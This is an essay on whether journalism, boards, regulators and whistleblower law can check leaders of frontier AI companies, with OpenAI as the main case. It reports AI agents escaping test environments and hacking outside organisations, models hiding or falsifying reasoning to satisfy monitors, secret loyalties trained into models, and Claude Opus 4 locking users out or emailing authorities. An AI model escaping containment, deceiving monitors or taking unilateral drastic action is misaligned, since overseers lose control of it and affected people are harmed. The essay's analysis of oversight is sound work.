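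Shareholders have a weaker power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original conversion plan, explains in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that removal takes a two-thirds vote and that shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the Group, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If votes are proportional to shares, the other shareholders have 74% of the votes, and removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about 90% of those votes (66.7 / 74). Microsoft alone could block the attempt. Even if the attempt succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

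A stock market listing, which OpenAI has been considering for 2027, would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to create most new kinds of voting shares, and the Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to give up its sole right to appoint directors.

On paper, then, a majority of the Foundation's board could end Altman's tenure, but in practice the two boards have nearly the same members. At the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the Group's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Two bank CEOs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). California's conditions gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to add a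 second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not named one by September and that both bankers' companies are OpenAI customers. The Foundation is a weak check on the company, even if every one of its directors is honest, because most of them would have to discipline themselves.

The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman once, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Gerut (2024) recounts in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that hundreds of employees signed an open letter demanding his return, that Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, openly backed him, and that he was chief executive again within days. The directors had all the legal power they needed, but staff and investors could make using it too damaging.

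### Exit agreements, May 2024

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause allowing it to do so, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that contained such a clause and carried Altman's signature, though the signature does not prove that he had read the clause. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

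No regulator or court had ordered this. The most likely explanation is pressure from OpenAI's own staff, who would all face the same paperwork when they left. The terms also barred people from mentioning the agreement, so a departing employee could not easily learn that others had faced the same choice until Vox published the terms and made them common knowledge.

Dropping the clause was also an easy concession for OpenAI. Nobody had to resign, and the company lost no money if it had never enforced the clause. The change may have mattered more in the longer term, because former employees could now talk to reporters without risking most of their savings.

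### The New Yorker investigation, April 2026

On 6 April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had conducted more than 100 interviews. They had seen memos about Altman's conduct by two senior colleagues, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both later left to found their own companies. Farrow and Marantz described the contents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). But they wrote that neither set of documents contained a smoking gun.

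The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes many of the allegations along with the replies.

| What Farrow and Marantz reported | Reply |
|---|---|
| OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of its computing power. Four people who worked on or closely with the team said it got 1–2%, and a researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines. | OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for profitable work. |
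| As a deal with Microsoft was closing, Altman denied that it let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with other organisations, until Amodei read the clause aloud. | Altman does not remember this. |
| Notes from the time show that the director Holden Karnofsky voted against an earlier restructuring, but the minutes record an abstention. | OpenAI supplied the minutes and said that several employees recall an abstention. |
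| The law firm that reviewed Altman's 2023 dismissal produced no public report, and its briefings to directors were oral. | Altman believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge called that a lie. |

Thezvi, who is generally hostile to Altman, thought the article mostly fair but written to make incidents look suspicious.

The law firm, WilmerHale, had interviewed dozens of people and examined 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the old board had broad discretion to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about safety, finances or statements to investors. Some directors told Farrow and Marantz that doubts about the review might make another investigation necessary. None had become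 public by early December.

The people who could have acted on the article did very little. Three weeks after it appeared, the columnist Olson saw little chance that Altman would be dismissed again and thought the new directors were putting more pressure on the company to deliver returns to investors (*OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, 2026). In September Altman addressed the UN Security Council as OpenAI's chief (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). OpenAI has since delayed its stock market listing, but nothing connects the delay with the article.

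Prosecutors did take an interest in OpenAI that spring, but for other reasons. Florida sued the company and Altman personally, alleging that they had marketed ChatGPT to children while hiding its dangers, and state prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reading a gunman's conversations with the chatbot. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* also accuses both of ignoring internal safety warnings. That accusation overlaps with the article, but the case is about harm to users. In response to similar suits by other states, OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

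A week after publication, the law professor Kate Klonick asked the two reporters whether the legal issues they had raised were enough to stop or correct OpenAI's course (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, 2026). So far they have not been, and there are at least three possible reasons.

The people with the most power over Altman probably learned little from the article. The directors of 2023 had Sutskever's memos, acted on them and lost. Their successors joined knowing that the previous board had dismissed Altman over candour. At Uber, by contrast, Benchmark claimed that Travis Kalanick had hidden the misconduct from it. Most of the allegations against Altman also concerned how he treated colleagues and directors, rather than crimes a prosecutor could charge. The directors may also have read the article carefully and found it unconvincing, or thought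 the incidents too old to matter. Keeping the post after contested allegations is therefore not proof that an executive is entrenched, since the executive may simply have persuaded the board.

The episode therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if someone proved that a leader had misused a frontier model. It does show that a long, carefully reported article cannot by itself make a board act when the directors have already accepted the risk it describes.

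### What the Musk trial put on the record

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, sued the company and Altman over its move away from its nonprofit origins. Musk had a commercial interest in winning, and thezvi found Altman's account of their falling-out more accurate than Musk's. But a trial can produce evidence that reporters cannot get, because witnesses must testify under oath.

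Some of that evidence helped OpenAI. Kolter testified that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no pushback. Until then, the public knew that the committee could halt a release but not whether it had ever tried. Not For Private Gain calls this encouraging, although Kolter did not give details of when or why the committee did this.

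The suit did not remove Altman from his post or undo the restructuring. The Foundation still controlled the company in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, described below. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

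OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It told Forlini there had been a pattern of misconduct but did not specify it (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

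The three disagree. Korbak says managers told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of reading an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. Balesni thinks the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they deny leaking to The Information, a technology publication, concerns about monitoring a new model, and say colleagues are now afraid to speak up.

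Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because the company has not published its evidence and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a rule on handling documents while doing work that outside auditors depend on, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble.

Whoever is right, employees who saw a security guard walk Korbak out of the building, or read about it, will be more careful about what they tell outsiders. Publicity had reversed the exit terms in 2024, but it did not reverse the dismissals. Reversing the dismissals would have meant admitting that the company's stated reason was wrong, and it would have helped three people rather than everyone who might one day leave.

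Altman's return in 2023 showed that staff do not always use their leverage against the leadership. In 2026, Wang urged them to "take a stand" over the dismissals. Whether they do will depend on what they believe, and much of that comes from the company.

### From a break-in to a lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July and brought in METR, which published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI published its own report on 26 August.

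Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November he sued the Foundation and the Group. The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta blamed "an internal culture" that put growth and speed first, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), it had published technical reports, strengthened its safeguards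 and promised to keep working with Bonta's office.

According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested these figures, and the two counts may use different definitions. If the figures are correct and comparable, an official who could demand answers learned of about three times as many incidents as the company had published. In Watergate, too, investigators with subpoenas found much that reporters had missed.

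Within four months the break-in had led to a lawsuit by California, whereas the New Yorker investigation had led to no known official action. The break-in had an outside victim with its own reasons to speak, and OpenAI did not dispute that its agents were responsible. Bonta could also sue under existing law without having to prove intent.

This is better evidence for the value of enforcement than of investigative journalism. The victim and the company revealed the main facts themselves, although OpenAI might have said less, or said it later, if Hugging Face had kept quiet. No one accused OpenAI's leaders of ordering the attack. Bonta is asking a judge to change how the company works and to take away any profits from the alleged violations, but not to replace the chief executive.

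The European Commission moved more slowly. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, had judged the documents OpenAI first handed over voluntarily to be insufficient. In October it sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies in December 2026 or January 2027, although officially it was still assessing their replies.

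### What attorneys general and the EU can do

The fines California can impose are small unless a court counts many violations. The complaint asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). EconoTimes puts OpenAI's November revenue at roughly $50 billion a year, and at that rate the company takes in $400,000 in about four minutes. A court could count many more violations, for instance one for each customer who relied on a misleading statement. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably hurt OpenAI more than the fines, since it could slow development.

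Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, could also challenge the leadership through their power to supervise the Foundation as a charity. The Foundation's directors have a legal duty to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene if those directors failed to remove Group directors who were undermining the mission. An attorney general could go to court over the Foundation's conduct, the Foundation could then replace the Group's board, and the new board could dismiss Altman. No other public official has as direct a way to change who runs a developer of frontier models. But each step would take time, and a judge would need strong evidence before interfering with a board's choice of directors. Bonta's November lawsuit relies instead on consumer protection and public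 nuisance law.

The 2025 agreement also requires senior executives to be available to meet Bonta's office at least quarterly, and the company to report publicly every year on progress towards its mission. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it. However, its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had staff of its own. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the break-in. It is not publicly known whether the committee knew of the earlier failures to contain agents.

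State officials may lose some of their powers to the federal government. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general opposed a proposal in Congress to override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the proposal out of that year's defence bill, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Bonta's lawsuit is less exposed to such challenges than a suit under an AI statute would be, because it relies on laws against nuisance and deceptive business practices, which apply to every company.

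The EU can impose larger fines. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales, or about $1.5 billion for OpenAI at its current revenue. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe. Its authority does not depend on OpenAI's leaders or on American politics, although the Commission may worry about the US government's reaction.

The weak point is the AI Act's scope. The Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that it covers them. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The same doubt would arise if executives deliberately misused a model that the company had never released. The Commission also cannot remove a chief executive, and OpenAI could pay the largest possible fine without changing its leadership,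 just as Facebook kept its leadership after paying a fine in 2019.

### Congress, campaign money and government reliance

In August 2026 House Democrats pressed OpenAI and Anthropic about rogue agents, according to a headline on NewsNow's *Sam Altman* page. They were in the minority, so they could not compel answers. Democrats won both houses in November and will take control of the committees in January 2027. They can then issue subpoenas, as Sam Ervin's committee did during Watergate.

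Even then, Congress could not dismiss a company's leaders, and new legislation needs President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses. The administration has favoured voluntary commitments. In October the industry agreed to a voluntary safety pact with Trump, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman* page. The new majority may therefore mainly affect what the public learns. If a committee obtains documents by subpoena, a state attorney general or a shareholder could use them as evidence for their own case.

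The industry also spends money to influence who is elected to Congress. Its best-known campaign group, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers who included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave as an individual. Such spending can make legislators reluctant to lead an investigation, even if the group's advertisements never mention AI. After the November 2026 elections, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that groups favouring safety rules had done well. Politicians therefore have less reason to fear the industry's spending than they did in 2025.

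The federal government is also a customer of OpenAI through a Pentagon contract, which may make officials slower to act against the company. But the government relies on OpenAI less than on SpaceX, because Anthropic, Google and others sell comparable models. It would rely more on one developer if that developer moved far ahead of the rest, or if agencies built their systems around its models and could no longer switch quickly.

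### Whistleblower law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law written to protect people who report dangers at companies that build frontier models. It forbids retaliation against employees who report that they reasonably believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53 itself. Larger developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

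SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who happens to discover misuse may not be covered. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to METR. Unless the three dismissed researchers also reported to one of the covered recipients, the law would probably not help Korbak, even if his account of his dismissal is accurate.

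Executives who secretly used a model to spy on competitors might not create a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, even if their conduct was illegal. An engineer who discovered the spying would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected crimes to the government or their superiors. Neither law protects someone who gives the records to a newspaper. The legally safe course for a source is therefore to go to an official, and the press learns of the spying only if that official acts or someone takes a greater risk.

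EU law goes further. Its whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they can protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act or when the public is in imminent danger. The rules may be of little help to a researcher who lives and works in San Francisco.

SB 53 also requires developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new framework to comply with the law, alongside its older and stricter one. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version because it applies mostly to models released outside the company, while the older framework also covers models used internally. An employee who reports that OpenAI broke a promise found only in the older framework may therefore not be reporting a violation of SB 53.

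## A leadership with exclusive use of frontier models: the case that has not happened

Every leader in the earlier cases depended on other people. Nixon needed 34 senators, Fujimori needed his generals and Travis Kalanick needed investors. They lost power when publication changed what those people would tolerate. Frontier models could make leaders less dependent on others. Nobody has shown that the leaders of any AI company have used models to entrench themselves, so any account of how exposure would work in that case must rely mostly on argument and partly on how companies already use their models.

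### Replacing the people a leader needs

The fullest argument is in Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. Keeping a company post after a scandal is a smaller goal, but it requires some of the same means. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and stress that the AI of early 2025 fell far short. With such AI, three developments would make a coup easier.

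A leadership with exclusive use of frontier models could have a workforce of AI systems that obey a single leader. People sometimes refuse orders, as Elliot Richardson did when Nixon told him to dismiss Archibald Cox. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and follow any lawful instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers successfully argue that this would hurt productivity. Nobody in the scenario is planning a coup at that point, but the company has lost the people who might have objected to one.

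A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve particular people against its stated purpose. An executive whose AI systems do the company's research could tell them to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models, without any other person hearing the instruction. That generation would help design its successors and could pass the loyalty on without further human instruction, until the company's customers, perhaps including an army, were using models that served the executive.

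*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, reports that people can already train secret loyalties into downloadable models in a form that escapes auditors who can only question the model from outside. It also mentions a released frontier model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as both intentional and undisclosed, so consulting those views does not prove that the model had one. The demonstrations also don't show that a loyalty could survive several generations of models, or that an executive could insert one while hundreds of engineers worked on the same system.

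Leaders could also gain exclusive access to the strongest models. Rising costs could leave only one or two companies at the frontier, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull ahead of the rest. Inside that company, managers might restrict access to the best models for safety reasons while the chief executive kept unlimited use of them.

Access has already narrowed at the company level. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside and outside them are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, because the models have been hard to contain or control in tests. But keeping a dangerous model from the public would also make the company's insiders its only users. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping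 a model internal doesn't make it safe". The current situation is still far from exclusive use by company leaders, because ordinary researchers use these models too. One of Anthropic's mathematicians used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's main model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### Fewer witnesses, more records

A newspaper usually needs a source, and the chance of finding one depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose each of n people has a 2% chance of talking to a reporter, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them talks is

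1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If each person who knows has a 2% chance of going to the press, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 98% for 200 people, 33% for 20 and 8% for four. In practice people influence one another, and a single dismissal can make everyone more cautious. Still, a leader who can use four people and a few thousand AI agents to do what used to take 200 employees is much less likely to be exposed.

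Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how fast AI is taking over this kind of work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that by August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development and collaborated on more than 90%, though none of the work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

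The 26% figure is rough. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude study how staff carried them out, and had a separate copy of Claude grade how far AI had taken over each kind of task. The figure also doesn't show how many people know about the work, since someone who directs ten agents still knows what they are for. But colleagues learn about each other's projects partly by helping with them, so they are less likely to find out what a project involves when its staff ask Claude for help instead. One Anthropic employee recalled that small favours between colleagues used to create "a little mutual awareness", and called each request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration".

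Sources have not run out yet. More than two dozen people spoke to Mills about the unreleased models.

AI agents also produce records that human conspirators would avoid making. Anthropic's software screens every action its agents take, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system reviews finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes the 50 or so most serious to people. These systems look for misbehavior by agents rather than by executives, and an executive who controlled them could exempt some projects. The transcripts may also be misleading, since Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it to satisfy monitors. Even so, a log of what agents did could settle a dispute, as Nixon's tapes did, if somebody copied it before the leaders deleted it.

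Leaders could also use frontier models to look for whoever leaked a document. A model could compare a leaked memo with every version in circulation, list who had opened each one, and search those people's messages for contact with reporters. Investigators can already do this by hand for a few suspects, but a model could do it for the whole staff every day. Leaders might still identify a source and not act against him, as when Nixon left Mark Felt at the FBI for fear of what else he might disclose. The searches would probably do more to deter people who have not yet talked, because they would expect to be caught.

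### AI systems as witnesses

Forethought proposes that developers configure AI systems to alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. Every AI agent working on the scheme would then be a possible source, so using AI in place of staff would increase the number of possible sources instead of reducing it.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes tests in which the model came across serious wrongdoing by its users, had the technical means to act and had instructions to take initiative. The model sometimes locked the users out of their systems or e-mailed journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that a model could act on incomplete or misleading information, and did not offer this behaviour as a safeguard. Someone could also exploit it by feeding a model forged documents about an innocent person.

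A more basic weakness is that whoever controls a model's training can remove its refusal to help with crimes. Forethought quotes OpenAI's description of research versions of its models, which the company trains to help even when the answer would be unsafe. The public can't use these versions, but senior people inside a company might be able to. Forethought suggests that developers stop making them, or require several people to approve each use. Without such a rule, a model's refusal does little to constrain a leader who can switch to a version that complies.

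An auditor may also struggle to find a secret loyalty in a model without access to its training data. Forethought cites an experiment in which teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The teams that could examine the training data found it, and the team that could only question the model did not. Reporters can normally only question the model too, unless an insider supplies the training data.

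### Getting the story published

Models could help reporters most with large leaks. Hundreds of journalists worked on the Panama Papers, but a small newsroom with a capable model could now search a comparable archive for names, dates and contradictions. Reporters would still have to check what it found. Uploading a company's stolen records to that company's own chatbot could reveal the investigation, so a rival's model or a downloadable one would be safer.

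The leaders could use their models to hack reporters' devices or prepare hundreds of lawsuits. Daphne Caruana Galizia faced more than 40 libel suits, and lawyers had to write each one. A newsroom could use AI to answer such suits, but it would still have to pay for court time and could lose.

Independent evaluators are another route to publication, but they depend heavily on the company. METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's break-in, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the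 evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up other developers.

METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic had confirmed in September that it planned to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its employees'. A leadership with something to hide could cancel such an arrangement, but the cancellation would at least be visible. Cox's dismissal hurt Nixon because it was visible.

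### When the prize is enormous

In Besley and Prat's model of media capture, a ruler silences media outlets if the total cost of doing so is less than the value of staying in power. Control of the most powerful technology could be worth trillions of dollars, far more than any news organisation earns from a story, so no realistic number of outlets would make silencing them too expensive.

Three things could still prevent the purchase. The leader has to pay with resources available now, not with the future gains that make r so large. Some owners will not sell at any price. Each bribe also adds another person who knows about the wrongdoing and can prove it, a risk the model leaves out. Montesinos's own records of his payments later became the evidence against him.

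The model also assumes that publication removes the ruler. Let d be the amount by which publication would reduce the leader's chance of staying in power. Silence is then worth dr rather than r, and the leader pays for it when

nτa < dr.

Suppose paying off each news outlet costs 3 and power is worth 2,000 to the leader. If publication would halve the leader's chances of keeping power (d = 0.5), silence is worth 1,000, and the leader would pay off as many as 333 outlets. If d is 0.001, silence is worth only 2, which is less than the price of one outlet, so the leader would pay off none. Pressure on the press should therefore be heaviest when a leader is powerful but still removable. A leader nobody could remove might leave newspapers entirely free, and readers could mistake that freedom for a sign that the press still mattered.

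### Getting people to believe it

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Model size and tailoring messages to the individual mattered less. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

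The larger gain came from training, which gives an advantage to whoever controls the model. Critics who rent access to it can usually change only its instructions, although they could train a downloadable model of their own. But the experiments measured opinions on policy among people who had agreed to a conversation. Persuading newspaper readers to disbelieve published documents is a different task, and many readers would not open the chat. In Hungary in 2026, AI-generated videos misled many viewers about what was real but did not persuade most voters that war was coming.

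A leader can also call the evidence fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this tactic in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real politicians' scandals. Politicians who falsely dismissed a written report as misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent, but the tactic largely failed against video.

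That pattern would help an AI company's leaders more than it would have helped Fujimori, because the evidence against them would probably consist of logs, messages and memos, whereas Montesinos was caught on video handing over cash. Video may also have become easier to dismiss since those experiments, now that anyone can generate a convincing clip.

Technical checks could restore some of the lost credibility. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a finished model (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) and keeping copies in several safe places. Companies could do the same with their logs. If an outside auditor held the fingerprints, a reporter could show that a leaked log matched the original, and a claim of forgery would fail. The auditor would need to get the fingerprints before the scandal, while the leaders still had reasons to cooperate.

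The wider public may matter less than a few dozen people with authority, as it did in the early months of Watergate. Directors and prosecutors can call witnesses and compare documents with originals, so they would be harder to fool than the public unless they relied on the company's own models for advice. Forethought describes a scenario in which officers hack the AI system that advises most of a country's military and have it tell everyone at once that a coup already has broad support. Each person then stays passive, falsely believing that the others have accepted the coup. A company's leaders could try something similar with officials who ask its chatbot how serious a scandal is.

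### Getting someone to act, and the leader to obey

Institutions act slowly even when they believe a press report. Forethought points out that large antitrust cases often take years, that legislatures rarely have powers aimed at one company, and that a chief executive can hide economic power in subsidiaries or in companies that allies own. AI could help the company's lawyers find more ways to delay. Prosecutors could use AI too, but a company that keeps its best models to itself will have better AI than they do.

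Competition between laboratories is the most promising remedy. A rival with a model of similar strength can lend it to auditors, hire engineers who leave in protest and take over government contracts. It also has a commercial reason to help expose its competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold powerful unreleased models, so neither has exclusive access to the frontier. But rivals cannot be relied on to protect the public interest, because they may want to avoid rules that would bind them too. Forethought also warns that a leading company could lobby for restrictions on its rivals or sabotage their training runs.

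The last step requires the leader to obey the courts. Nixon gave up the tapes because defying the Supreme Court would have left him dependent on senators whose support he was already losing. An executive who ignored a court today would soon face employees who did not want to go to prison, frozen bank accounts and, eventually, the police. AI agents could replace the employees, but they can't unfreeze an account or physically stop the police. Forethought's scenarios of outright defiance therefore involve armed robots or drones, either built in secret or hacked and taken from the state's forces.

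### Three stages of dependence

What exposure could achieve depends mainly on whom the leaders still need.

| Stage | Whom the leaders need | What a published story could do | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | Staff, investors, chip suppliers and licensing authorities | Lead any of these to withdraw, and force a resignation | Kalanick at Uber |
| Protected | A government that relies on their models | Make protecting them too costly for the government | Montesinos under Fujimori |
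| Self-sufficient | Nobody | Inform people who can't act on it | None |

The main AI companies still depend on their staff, suppliers and investors, although SpaceX has some protection because a government would find it hard to replace. Anthropic's people still choose research goals and review results. Frontier companies buy chips and electricity from others and raise enormous sums from investors. Press exposure could therefore work as it did at Uber, where investors could push Kalanick out without needing the legal power to dismiss him, because he needed their money. Staff could also apply pressure, but only if they turned against the leaders, and OpenAI's employees sided with Altman in 2023.

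Leaders protected by a government could survive a revolt by investors or staff, because the government would supply money or order the work to continue. Reporters would then have to persuade the government, or the voters who could replace it, to act. A government might overlook a company's spying on its competitors, but it would have its own reasons to act if the company had spied on ministers. Fujimori turned against Montesinos within two days of the broadcast, once protecting him had become more dangerous than dropping him. Such a break is much easier when the government has another supplier. If acting against the company would leave the government without its cyber defences, even a proven crime might lead only to hearings and a fine.

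To be self-sufficient, leaders would need AI systems that could run and repair data centres, produce electricity, replace chips and defend the sites. No company is close to this. If one managed it, press exposure could still embarrass its leaders or help people protect themselves, but it could not remove them in any of the ways it has removed people in the past.

Leaders can move between these stages gradually, and one group may lose its leverage years before another. Employees could lose theirs first, since AI already does much of their work, while chip suppliers could keep theirs for much longer.

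### Why the months matter

Nixon resigned 22 months after the Washington Post's story about the sabotage campaign. Nawaz Sharif lost office almost 16 months after the Panama Papers, and even Kalanick's fall took four months. Meanwhile, the balance of power between each leader and the institutions changed only slowly.

AI could reduce a company's need for its staff much faster. Anthropic estimates that the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, the length would grow about 45-fold (2^5.5) in 22 months. The share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, so an inquiry opened in February would have been only six months old when the staff's role had visibly shrunk. Prosecutors might begin a case while the company still needed its engineers and finish after it no longer did.

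Estimates of the speed of AI progress vary. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Davidson gave a 40% chance that, once AI had fully automated AI research, better software alone would bring three years' progress in the first four months. Kalanick's four months would then be equivalent to three years of AI progress. This is one researcher's forecast, and no company has yet fully automated AI research.

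Faster research doesn't by itself free a company from its suppliers. Factories and power stations take years to build, and if a model designs a better chip, somebody still has to manufacture it. Months of exclusive use matter most for employees' leverage and for the gap between a company and its auditors, both of which can change as quickly as software does.

Early exposure is therefore more valuable than complete exposure. A short, well-documented early story that the chief executive has sole access to a model without safeguards might achieve more than a full account, published two years later, of how the executive used it. Using such a model may not be illegal, so reporters might have no crime to prove. Forethought recommends that companies disclose who uses their AI systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power, and that they share this information with journalists where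 possible.

### Could a state simply switch it off?

Police do not have to outsmart a frontier model to disconnect it, because the data centre it runs in is a large building in a known place with a heavy power supply. This is a strong objection to the idea that controlling such a model puts anyone beyond the reach of the law, and it is close to decisive in the case of dependent leaders.

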